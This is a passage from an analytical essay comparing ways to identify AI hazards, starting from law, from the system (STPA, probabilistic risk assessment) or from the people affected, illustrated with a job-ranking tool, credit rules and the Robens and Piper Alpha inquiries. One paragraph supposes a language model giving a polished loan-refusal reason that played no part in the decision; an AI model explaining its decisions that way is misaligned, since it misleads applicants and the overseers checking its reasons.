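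In April 2026, the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it argues that ECOA contains no wording about effects and that the Federal Reserve relied only on legislative history when it introduced the test in 1977. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA supports such a test. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and finalised the rule as proposed. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, objected strongly in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date.

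Intentional discrimination, which can include the deliberate use of a proxy, remains illegal. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* also advises creditors to keep testing for disparate impact, because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still recognise it. But of all the hazards, Regulation B now does least to reveal proxies that a model finds without anyone intending it. A bank could base its list of hazards on the current text in good faith and omit the form of discrimination that machine learning is most likely to produce.

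The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the ban now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate and no longer covers statements that merely create a negative impression. The Federal Reserve introduced the ban in 1975 to protect people before they apply, a stage that an assessment can easily overlook. If a bank's chatbot steers older customers away from a loan, they never enter the lending data, so a test of approval rates will not detect the problem.

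The case that inspired the effects test was about hiring, so its reasoning fits the job-ranking tool even better than it fits loans.

### Model risk from the bank's side

US banking regulators focus instead on the risks that the same software poses to banks. Guidance from 2011 required banks to manage "model risk", which arises when a model contains errors or people use it wrongly. The guidance described the consequences as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Under this approach, the unfair refusal of an applicant counts mainly if it harms the bank.

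On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new version covers development, testing, validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside suppliers. The OCC expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize banks for not following it.

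The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. The agencies announced that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of both. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models among the documents the agencies rescinded. Assessors can still use the rescinded documents to find hazards.

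### When a general-purpose model enters the sector

The three sectors differ in what they give an assessor to start with.

| | Medical devices (US) | Machinery (EU) | Credit (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the hazards are | Very: one list per device type | Specific on injuries, less so on failures of AI | The assessor infers them from applicants' rights |
| Experience behind them | Clinical evidence, often on a single new device | Decades of workplace accidents | Decades of discrimination and disputes |
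| Narrow assumption | The device reports a fixed set of results | The machine has a defined task | A creditor can identify its main reasons |

A more specific list of hazards can rest on less experience. FDA based its list of risks for retinal software on the first device of that type, while the broader categories in ISO 12100 draw on experience with a great many machines. The FDA list is still easier to use, but an assessor should expect it to miss problems that appear only after thousands of clinics have used such software.

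Rules that assume a narrow use are hard to apply to general-purpose models. Section 886.1100 requires test results for every outcome a device reports, but a model that answers any question about a retinal photograph has no fixed set of outcomes to test. A manufacturer could restrict the model's answers to "refer" and "do not refer", and FDA's three risks would fit again. But if another company supplies the model and updates it without notice, the manufacturer may be unable to judge whether an update has made the device less safe.

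FDA's authority also depends on a product's intended use. The retinal rules may never apply to a general chatbot that nobody markets for diagnosis, even if patients upload retinal photographs to it. Those patients face the same danger of a missed disease without the protection of a clinical trial or a trained operator.

A robot that follows spoken instructions creates a similar difficulty for machinery rules. "Clear the table" could mean moving cups, a lit candle or a cat. The manufacturer cannot list every task in advance, so checking each task against each type of hazard no longer covers everything the robot might do. The manufacturer can still limit where the arm moves and how much force it uses, and these limits work whichever model controls the arm.

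A language model can produce a clear, polite reason for any loan refusal, even if that reason had no influence on the decision. Regulation B's duty to give the actual reasons for a refusal applies whatever technology the bank used, but a fluent explanation makes a breach harder to notice. A bank can test for this by changing the item that the explanation cites and checking whether the decision changes.

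## The case for starting from how the system works

Suppose two employers buy the same tool for ranking job applicants. The first gets 40 applications for a post, and its recruiter reads all of them, using the ranking only to set the order. The second gets 400, and its software automatically rejects everyone ranked below tenth. The model and the provider's compliance file are the same in both cases, but only the second employer rejects people without anyone reading their applications.

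Safety engineers give cases like this as their main reason for starting with the system. Legislators wrote one text for thousands of products and could not have known about the second employer's rejection emails. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, a system's specific hazards depend on the details of its design and on how the people and machines in it control one another. An assessor who starts from a statute finds the hazards that many systems share but may miss those specific to her own.

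Compliance is also weak evidence of safety. Laws mostly set requirements for one thing at a time, such as data, logs or oversight, and every part of a system can meet its requirement while the parts together cause harm. Leveson (2013) argues that a method she developed for analysing whole systems identifies more causes of accidents than older techniques do, and that many of these causes can occur without any part failing.

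Someone who holds this view can want the provider to meet every legal requirement and still think that reading them is a poor way to find out what could go wrong.

### What the Robens committee found

For more than a century, the British Parliament dealt with dangers at work one at a time, often after a disaster. By 1970 there were nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of detailed rules under them, yet about 1,000 people a year were still dying at work. The government asked a committee led by Lord Robens to review the whole system. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, reproduces the committee's 1972 report.

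The committee thought there was too much law. It argued that having so many rules encouraged people to see safety as a job for outside agencies. Many of the rules were also out of date. For example, one set from 1921 covered a lead-making process that nobody used any more.

The committee's most useful evidence for hazard identification is a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. Of the 270 reportable accidents in that time, only 50 (19%) were clearly due to breaches of regulations. The committee thought more regulations would not have helped with most of the others, because they came from habits of work, untidy sites and human error. Someone who had looked for hazards only by working backwards from the regulations would probably have missed many of the causes of these accidents.

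The 19% is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because accidents that the rules prevented could not be among the 270. The death rate in factories fell from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, under the kind of detailed rules that the committee criticised. Better technology and medicine contributed to the fall, but the rules probably did too. The survey shows that many hazards lay outside the rules, but not that the rules addressed the wrong ones.

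The committee also described a case in which officials began by asking which law applied. Fire officers visited Dudgeons Wharf, where contractors were to demolish old oil tanks, and concluded that the site might legally be a factory, which would make it the factory inspectorate's responsibility. The factory inspector was unsure which of two sets of rules covered it and asked his superior. Two weeks later, they still had no answer when there was an explosion. The committee did not blame the explosion on this legal question, but it thought the officials had needed to know who understood such tanks best.

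The committee wanted employers to take more responsibility for finding and controlling their own hazards, using techniques such as hazard analysis and safety audits. The Health and Safety at Work Act followed in 1974. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) cites research by Chris Sirrs suggesting that the committee relied heavily on the views of the government department that sponsored it. The committee also quickly dismissed the trade unions' case for more inspectors and higher fines. Its report is therefore better evidence of what the old rules missed than of how well self-regulation would work.

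### What the Piper Alpha inquiry found

In July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 men. Workers on the night shift had tried to start a pump without knowing that a relief valve was missing and that the cover in its place leaked. Nobody had told them at the shift handover, and the permit system meant to track the maintenance had failed.

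Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, published his report in 1990. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform a month before the disaster, but Cullen found the department's inspections "superficial to the point of being little use" (Vielvoye, 1990). He also criticised many safety regulations for imposing solutions instead of setting objectives, and warned that compliance could take precedence over wider safety considerations.

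His main recommendation was that every operator submit a "safety case", a document showing that it could run its installation safely. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, explains the new duty from the regulator's side. Operators had to show that they had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and the regulator had to accept the case. New regulations would mostly set goals, although the energy secretary expected that some detailed rules would still be necessary (Hansard, 1990).

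The disaster supports the engineers' view in one important respect. Cullen recalled in a later speech that the platform's managers had not systematically identified and assessed its hazards. But they knew about the worst of them. Consultants warned in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight, and two later internal reports contained similar warnings. The managers did not believe such a fire would happen and rejected further protection as impractical. A longer list of hazards would not have helped much if they had dismissed the additional ones too.

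Piper Alpha is also a poor example of a compliant but unsafe system, because its operator, Occidental, had already paid a fine over an earlier accident in which the same permit system broke down.

Both inquiries provide little direct evidence about AI because they dealt with physical accidents, where the injury is usually obvious and engineers understand many of the causes. An applicant whom a ranking tool treats unfairly may never find out. The reforms were also legal changes that required companies to search for hazards, and the state spent more on supervising them. Annual funding for the offshore regulator was to rise from £13 million to £35 million within four years.

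Article 9 of the AI Act already imposes a duty to search for hazards, and the articles after it set detailed requirements. British experience is a good reason not to treat those requirements as a complete list of hazards, but it does not show whether an assessor should read them first or last.

### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for such a search. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains this view and adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error. Engineers have used STPA widely in aviation and other dangerous industries, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives directions for using it on real projects.

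STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than the product safety standards, where it means any potential source of harm. A presentation published by INCOSE, a society for systems engineers, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss when combined with some worst-case conditions in the system's surroundings. Having the only backup generator in a basement that floods would be a hazard under this definition, but the flood itself would not.

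Thomas (2020) divides the method into four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and decide where the system ends.
2. **Model the control structure.** Draw who or what directs whom, and what information comes back.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, ask when it would create a hazard if the controller did not take it, took it, took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long.
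4. **Identify loss scenarios.** Work out why a controller might act in this way, and how a loss could follow.

The fourth step relies on a simple model of decisions. In Thomas (2018), a controller, which can be a person or a machine, acts on beliefs about the process it controls and updates them from feedback. If the feedback is missing or misleading, the controller can make a bad decision even though nothing has broken.

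### STPA applied to the ranking tool

An analyst might begin with three losses: a suitable applicant loses a chance of work, an applicant's private information reaches people who should not have it, and the employer hires badly. Two hazards that could lead to the first loss are:

- The employer is relying on scores that do not reflect how well applicants could do the job.
- Applications stand rejected although nobody has read them.

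Neither of these states is itself a loss. If all the unread applications came from people without an essential qualification, no suitable applicant would have missed out. In the worst case, one of the unread applications came from the best applicant.

The next step is to work out who controls what.

| Controller | What it can do | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Train the model; release updates | Test results; employers' complaints |
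| Employer | Enter the job description; set recruiters' deadlines and targets | How long posts stay vacant; how new staff perform |
| Recruiter | Shortlist or reject applicants; depart from the ranking | Scores; the contents of any CVs they open |
| Model | Rank applications | Past hiring decisions |

None of the parties in the table learns anything from rejected applicants. Applicants could complain, but most would not know they had anything to complain about. The provider, the employer and the recruiter can therefore go on believing that the tool works well.

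For the third step, the analyst needs a precise way to describe an unsafe action. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* breaks the description into the controller, the action, whether the controller takes it, and the context. In its example, an operator commands a train's doors to open while the train is moving.

One unsafe control action for the ranking tool is the recruiter rejecting applications that nobody has read. The recruiter may believe that a low rank means an applicant is unqualified, and will not find out otherwise without opening the CV. Other likely causes are the workload and the pressure not to depart from the ranking, discussed earlier. The control structure shows that the employer is responsible for both.

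The provider might also release a new version of the model while an employer is partway through ranking the applicants for a post. Suppose the new version scores applicants six points higher on average, and the employer shortlists everyone with at least 75. An applicant who scored 72 on Monday is not shortlisted, while an equally good applicant scores 78 on Thursday and gets an interview. This can happen even if both versions rank people equally well when used alone.

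This could happen because the provider's engineers do not know which vacancies are open. They may believe the versions are interchangeable because both passed the same tests. The recruiter cannot correct the mistake if the screen does not show which version produced each score. Keeping one version for each vacancy, or scoring everyone again after an update, would remove most of the problem.

### Comparing the results with the legal list

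An earlier section inverted the AI Act's requirements for the same tool, and the resulting list only partly overlaps with this one.

| Hazard or risk source | Starting from the Act | Starting from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters reject good applicants unread | Found, through automation bias in Article 14(4)(b) | Found, along with the employer's deadlines and targets |
| Past hiring data includes few disabled applicants | Found at once, in Article 10(3) | Found only if the analyst asks why the scores are wrong and knows about training data |
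| Attackers manipulate the model or its input | Found in Article 15 | Easy to miss unless the analyst considers deliberate misuse |
| A recruiter stops the tool halfway through the applications | Easy to miss, because Article 14(4)(e) asks for a way to stop it | Found by asking what happens if an action stops too soon |
| Two versions of the model score applicants for one post | Not named | Found by asking about timing |
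| The tool reads applicants' emotions | Prompted by the Article 5 ban for workplaces | Found only if the analyst counts the intrusion as a loss |

Legislators drew on what people already knew about biased data and attacks, so the Act is better than STPA at naming flaws common to many AI systems. STPA is better at finding problems of timing and responsibility within one organisation. It also identifies who could prevent the harm, which the legal text often does not specify.

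The difference is partly that a law can cover a hazard without bringing it to mind. Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and a lawyer could well argue that mixing two versions breaches this requirement. But few people would think of the mixed scores from reading it.

The table cannot show which method finds more, since an analyst who knows one list will find it easier to think of the entries on the other. A fair comparison would need separate teams to use the two methods on the same AI system. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) studied a suitable system, an AI tool that shortlists job applicants, but applied only its own STPA-based approach. Its published tables of losses and hazards cover only transparency, so they cannot be used to compare the methods on discrimination or unread applications.

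### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment also starts from the system, but it gives assessors a prepared list to work through. Engineers developed it for nuclear power and spaceflight, where they could often combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other components into a probability of failure for the whole system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network does not divide into such components and an AI system can find new ways to fail.

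The method replaces the list of components with a taxonomy of a system's "aspects". These include its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessor considers what hazards each aspect could create and traces a path from the aspect to the harm. She then estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and records her evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

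For the ranking tool, one capability might be inferring an illness from a gap in a CV, and one affordance might be sending rejection emails without a recruiter's approval. An assessor could list both even if the law mentioned neither. However, the framework is meant for general-purpose AI and its effects on society, so much of it would be irrelevant to a small provider of recruitment software.

A prepared taxonomy makes the search depend less on what one assessor thinks of. But as with any list, assessors may stop searching too early, and the probability bands do not help with hazards nobody has identified.

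### Where the law enters a systems analysis

An engineer who starts from the system still has to use the law, and STPA has room for it at three points.

The analyst can count breaches of the law as losses in the first step. INCOSE's examples of losses include "legal entanglements" as well as death, injury and pollution. If the loss is "an applicant sues the employer", a confidentiality agreement would prevent it without making the tool any fairer. "The employer discriminates against an applicant" is better wording because it keeps the analysis on the person the law protects.

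Counting duties as losses can also leave people out of the analysis. Four of Zhou and Chen's eight transparency losses are missing documents, such as records of how developers trained the algorithm. The matching hazards are that nobody obtained those documents, which almost repeats the losses. An analyst who followed this pattern would learn whether the documentation was complete but very little about what might happen to applicants.

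Legal requirements can also serve as constraints, conditions that the system must always satisfy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints by inverting hazards. If the hazard is that applications are rejected unread, the constraint is that nobody may reject an application before a person has read it. Schnitzer and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from the Act's requirements back to risk sources.

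The analyst can add requirements from the Act to her own constraints and then look for ways the system could fail to enforce them. For instance, Article 14 requires that people can override the tool's output. The provider may supply a button for this, but the recruiter will rarely press it if the employer demands a written justification every time.

Legal lists are also useful as a check at the end. The analyst can take each of the 40 risk sources from Schnitzer and colleagues and ask where in her control structure it could arise. When she gets to data poisoning, she might notice that applicants supply the text the model reads, and that data on today's hires may be used to train the model next year. If she had drawn applicants only as people affected by the system, she would have to change the diagram. If she leaves the list until the end, she is less likely to look only for the risks on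 it, although an analyst who already knows the Act well cannot avoid thinking of it.

### Cost, skill and the choice of losses

STPA takes much longer than reading a list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. The defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first, presumably because the defects would have been fixed. If that judgement is right, the pilot was worth the engineers' time, but hindsight makes it easier to see what would have prevented an incident. A company with six employees might not be able to spare two engineers even part-time.

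Such a company could do a smaller analysis, since STPA allows an analyst to start with the most serious losses and stop there for now. The ranking tool's provider could draw the control structure and examine the recruiter's and employer's actions in a few days. This would probably be worthwhile even for a firm that takes its other hazards from the law.

The results also depend on the analyst. Thomas (2024) expects a short tutorial to produce superficial analysis. He contrasts it with a course of about 40 hours of hands-on instruction, in which participants must meet 25 criteria to get a certificate. Thomas teaches the method, so he has an interest in training, but an inexperienced analyst could easily go wrong. Zhou and Chen's example table covers what happens when the AI system gives or does not give an explanation. It has no column for timing, so someone who relied on it could miss the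 case where an explanation reaches an applicant after the employer has filled the job.

Readers of legal texts also disagree, as the modest agreement among Schnitzer and colleagues' four raters showed, but they can point to the sentence they disagree about. Two analysts who draw different control structures have no common text to consult, and an auditor may find it hard to tell which of them left something out.

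The most serious difficulty with STPA is the choice of losses, because every later step depends on it and the method leaves it to whoever commissions or carries out the analysis. An engineering team has no public mandate to make such choices. For the emotion-reading software discussed earlier, a team could list wrong readings as a loss and never consider whether employers should read emotions at all. The analysis would then be thorough but still miss the harm that led the EU to ban the practice.

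An analyst can reduce the problem by taking some losses from the law, but these will include only harms that legislators chose to address. Analysts using STPA usually ask stakeholders what they consider unacceptable, and the difficulty is then deciding who the stakeholders are. Zhou and Chen identify seven groups, including suppliers, regulators and the people who use an AI system to make decisions. Job applicants could count only as members of the general public, a group that Zhou and Chen leave out of their diagram of who depends on whom.

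## The case for starting from the people affected

In 2023, pupils at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which spread through messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the girls in the pictures had never used the app. They knew immediately that it had hurt them, but the EU did not ban such systems until 2026. The app's developers must have known what it did, but evidently did not treat that as a harm to prevent.

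People who want to start from those affected argue that risk assessment exists to prevent harm to people, so it should begin with those people and what they could lose. Both other starting points describe the loss in an institution's terms. A lawyer reading the AI Act writes down "insufficiently representative data", and a safety engineer writes down an unsafe action by the recruiter. A woman the ranking tool keeps rejecting might say that she has spent her savings and no longer applies for jobs she could do well. The engineer will find these harms only if somebody listed them as losses at the start.

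Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that developers and deployers have little incentive to report harms that could expose them to legal or financial trouble.

The claim that the people affected know first is only partly true. A rejected job applicant knows she was rejected, but usually doesn't know that software ranked her or that it marked her down for a career gap. She can describe how the harm affects her life better than anyone else can, but she can tell an assessor little about its cause.

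### An assessment that some deployers must carry out

Article 27 of the AI Act makes part of this view a legal duty by requiring certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the article.

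Oddly, this means that a town council using the ranking tool to hire 40 people a year must do the assessment, but a supermarket chain using it to hire 20,000 need not. Data protection law may still require the chain to do a narrower assessment of how it handles applicants' data.

The council's assessment must cover:

- how it will use the tool in its hiring process
- how long and how often it will use it
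- which categories of people this is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of the provider's information
- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The council has to identify the people affected before it identifies the risks, whereas Articles 10 to 15 start from data, logs and oversight. The order matters because someone who has written down "people returning from parental leave" is more likely to ask how the tool treats career gaps.

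In similar cases, the article also lets the council rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. But if the earlier assessment covered accountants and the council is now hiring street cleaners, many applicants may have no formal CV, and the old list of risks could omit those they face.

The official template is still a draft. The European Commission's AI Office published it on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU's rights agency, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. It has also invited deployers to test the draft on their own systems. Once the duty begins in December 2027, deployers will have to use the final template and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The template's wording matters a great deal because a team can stop looking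 for hazards when it reaches the end of a list.

### From a right to a concrete harm

"Non-discrimination" is too abstract to check a ranking tool against. The Act prescribes no method for making it concrete, and Mantelero (2024) discusses several possible models. One model comes from ECNL, a European civil society organisation, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. ECNL's *Fundamental rights impact assessments* describes how the deployer uses scenarios to identify risks to rights, assesses how severe and how likely they are, and then chooses countermeasures. The council might write scenarios like these:

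| Right | Scenario | What the applicant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | The ranking includes a timed online test that people using screen readers cannot finish | The job, and probably any idea of why |
| Protection of personal data | The tool infers an illness from a two-year gap and shows recruiters a warning | Control over who knows about the illness, even if the council hires her |
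| Effective remedy | Nobody at the council can reconstruct the score | The chance to have a mistake corrected |

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a similar method for EU-funded research projects, though it is not official guidance on the Act. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method has four levels each for likelihood and severity and is applied to one right at a time, without numerical scores or averaging across rights. The ban on averaging is sensible because an average can hide a high rating for one right. If an assessor rated six rights from 1 to 4 and gave five a 1 and one a 4, the average would be only 1.5.

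The method still depends on somebody thinking of the scenario. An official who has never used a screen reader may not realise that the time limit on a test is a problem for people who use one.

### The same tool in two towns

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) criticise the Act in *AI Risk Assessment* for sorting systems into fixed classes by field of use. They were writing about the 2023 draft, but the final Act still largely does this. Their alternative adapts a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and later climate research, in which the risk from a storm depends on both the storm and who is in its path.

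An assessor using it describes a scenario in four parts:

1. **Hazard:** the sources of possible damage, such as biased data or careless supervision. This use of the word is broader than the one in earlier sections and includes risk sources.
2. **Exposure:** the people, property, rights and values within reach of the hazard.
3. **Vulnerability:** whatever makes them easier to hurt, such as poverty, poor health or having nobody to complain to.
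4. **Response:** what already reduces the danger, such as data protection law or a second recruiter's review.

Two hypothetical employers use the ranking tool in exactly the same way. One is in a capital city, where most applicants already have jobs and could apply to 50 similar firms. The other is the largest employer in a town whose main factory closed last year, and many of its applicants have been out of work for months. The Act puts both uses in the same class, and an STPA diagram of who controls what could be identical for both. But a wrong score does much more damage in the town, because applicants there have greater exposure and vulnerability.

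The factors within each part can also interact. Novelli and colleagues distinguish three ways, which are easy to picture with the ranking tool:

- **Aggregate:** biased data and a hurried recruiter arise separately, and each adds to the risk.
- **Compounding:** two factors together have an effect that neither has alone. The tool might shortlist 60% of older men and younger women but only 40% of older women and younger men. If the four groups are the same size, a test by sex and another by age will both show 50% for everyone.
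- **Cascading:** one factor sets off the next. Nobody can explain the score, so the applicant cannot challenge it, and the mistake stays in the data for the next version of the tool.

Cases where vulnerabilities overlap and compound are the most useful for finding hazards, because providers often test one characteristic at a time. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) also makes these overlapping vulnerabilities central to its analysis of Article 27.

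Novelli and colleagues designed their framework mainly to measure risks and assign them to the right class, so they add a proportionality test that weighs the values a system serves against those it harms. That may be a reasonable way to decide how strictly to regulate a tool, but assessors should not apply it while still listing hazards, because they could leave out a hazard that looks small beside the employer's savings. They also should not discount a hazard at this stage because a response to it exists, since a complaints route on paper may not work.

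The framework also counts risks created by regulation, including the risks of whatever replaces a banned system. This is a fair challenge to assessors who start from the people affected. If the council gives up the tool, a tired official may skim 400 CVs instead, and applicants might fare no better.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) arranges the scenarios in layers, from general to specific. An assessor could start with "AI in recruitment", narrow it to "ranking applicants for a council", and then to "ranking applicants for street cleaning, many of whom apply by phone". Most of the useful detail is in the lowest layer, which takes time to write and requires knowing something about the applicants.

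### Harms collected from incidents

Instead of imagining scenarios, an assessor can begin with harms that have already happened to people. Abercrombie and colleagues built their taxonomy from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 incidents and issues involving AI and other automated systems. They did it in these steps:

1. An open call in June 2023 brought together more than 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists.
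2. The group surveyed about 50 users of the repository about what they needed, reviewed existing taxonomies and drafted a first version.
3. Outside experts commented on the draft.
4. From February to April 2024, members classified 39 incidents in nine rounds, making over 1,000 annotations. After each round they compared their answers and rewrote the definitions that had caused disagreement.

The result has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms. The types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. One incident can involve several harms, and annotators mark each as actual or potential.

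Checking the ranking tool against the nine types of harm adds some entries that the earlier methods did not. Under "psychological", a long run of unexplained rejections can destroy someone's confidence. Under "autonomy", applicants may start writing CVs for the software, leaving out voluntary work or a career change they are proud of. Of the eight other taxonomies that Abercrombie and colleagues compared with theirs, five omit autonomy and five omit reputational harm.

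The volunteers were outsiders in that they were independent of any employer, but many were academics and other specialists, and a rejected warehouse worker had no more say in the process than in the AI Act. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when the volunteers published it, and they doubted that such a labour-intensive process could last.

Jiao and colleagues took the incident approach further by recording how each harm came about. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD's incident monitor. For each incident, they recorded the harm to individuals, the harm to society and the main failure that led to it. Separating individual from societal harm helps with cases like Almendralejo, where images of one girl can spread through a whole school.

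| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or governance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or other technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

These figures tentatively support looking beyond the model. Jiao and colleagues treat them as provisional because coders agreed only moderately on the failures (0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). The coders also assigned each incident only one main failure, although many incidents had several causes.

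### What incident records undercount

In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Such an event has a date, a place and witnesses, so it reaches the news quickly. A teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot over two years is much harder for reporters to cover because it isn't a single event.

Jiao and colleagues warn that public reporting favours acute events that journalists and courts can easily recognise over harms that build up slowly, stay private or come to seem normal. They recorded 316 cases of sexualisation and 79 of addiction or compulsive use, but caution against concluding that sexualisation is the bigger problem. Their codebook has an entry for anxiety and distress, but no incidents are recorded under it.

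Harm from the ranking tool is mostly slow. The applicant's fourteen months of rejections include no single event that anyone would report, and she may blame herself. An assessor can therefore use the types of harm as prompts, but should not assume that a harm is rare because few incidents are recorded. The assessor could ask what each type would look like after a year of use, and check sources that incident databases rarely include, such as job centre records and surveys of people out of work.

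### When many employers buy the same tool

Suppose 10,000 suitable people each apply to the same five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 3 people in 10,000. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, they make the same mistakes, and 2,000 people are shut out everywhere.

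In both cases, each employer rejects 2,000 suitable applicants out of 10,000, and the total number of wrongful rejections is the same. Only the distribution of those rejections differs, and no employer can see that from its own records. An impact assessment by a single council would miss it, however careful the assessment was.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed mathematically that it can make hiring decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each employer than the alternative. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues measured the effect as the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects, divided by the share expected if the decisions were independent. In the example above, that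 ratio is 625. In their experiments on standard fairness datasets, systems that shared training data reliably produced more uniform outcomes, but sharing a large underlying model had mixed effects.

They also found that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. A tool could therefore treat men and women equally on average and still shut out the same individuals everywhere it is used, so tests for group discrimination are not enough.

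Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems for images, text and speech, though not hiring tools. It found that all the available systems got some of the same inputs wrong, and that improving individual systems rarely reduced the number of these shared failures.

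Real employers differ more than the example assumes. They write different job descriptions, set different cutoff scores and have different applicants, which makes rejections less uniform. But the market could make them more uniform. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, observes that a fairly small group of providers can standardise how employers use automated recommendations in recruitment.

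It is also debatable whether the same number of mistakes is worse when they fall on fewer people. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer need not wrong anyone, but that arbitrary exclusion from a large range of opportunities does. This seems right for jobs, because someone rejected by one employer can apply to another, while someone rejected by every employer may lose a career.

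Job applicants may notice a pattern of rejections across employers before anyone else does. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers using its software and been rejected every time. Workday denies that its products discriminate. In May 2025, a federal judge in California gave preliminary approval for age discrimination claims in the case to proceed collectively. The lawsuit does not establish that the software caused the rejections, but no single employer could have seen the pattern Mobley described.

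The provider could look for the effect by comparing results across its customers, if its contracts allow that. Authorities will receive Article 27 assessments, but most private employers do not have to send one, so authorities will see only part of the market.

### How rights differ from regulation

One objection is that starting from rights still means starting from the law, because legislators and courts define fundamental rights. Abercrombie and colleagues began with incidents, but they also drew on human rights charters for their first definitions.

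The objection is right about the vocabulary, but the assessor can ask a different question. Ferrigno and colleagues distinguish indirect from direct assessment. In an indirect assessment, she asks whether a scenario would break a legal obligation, which is close to inverting the Act's requirements. In a direct one, she asks how the scenario would affect the right itself, even if no obligation applies. For example, a tool could meet every data and oversight requirement and still ask questions that pressure applicants to reveal their family plans. In a direct assessment, she would list that as a harm to privacy without first looking for a rule against it.

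Starting from the people affected therefore differs from starting with regulation only when the assessor lists a person's loss before finding a provision that covers it. If users treat the template as a compliance form, the difference will mostly disappear.

An assessment based on rights can also miss harms. Lasek-Markey and Hogan look beyond the 23 rights they find in the AI Act, which suggests that an assessor should too. As Marciniak points out, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so an applicant cannot challenge every decision by a private employer under it. Even rejection by all five employers in the example may not violate anyone's rights. The Charter protects the right to engage in work, but no employer owes a particular applicant a job, and all five may have acted lawfully.

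### Who gets asked

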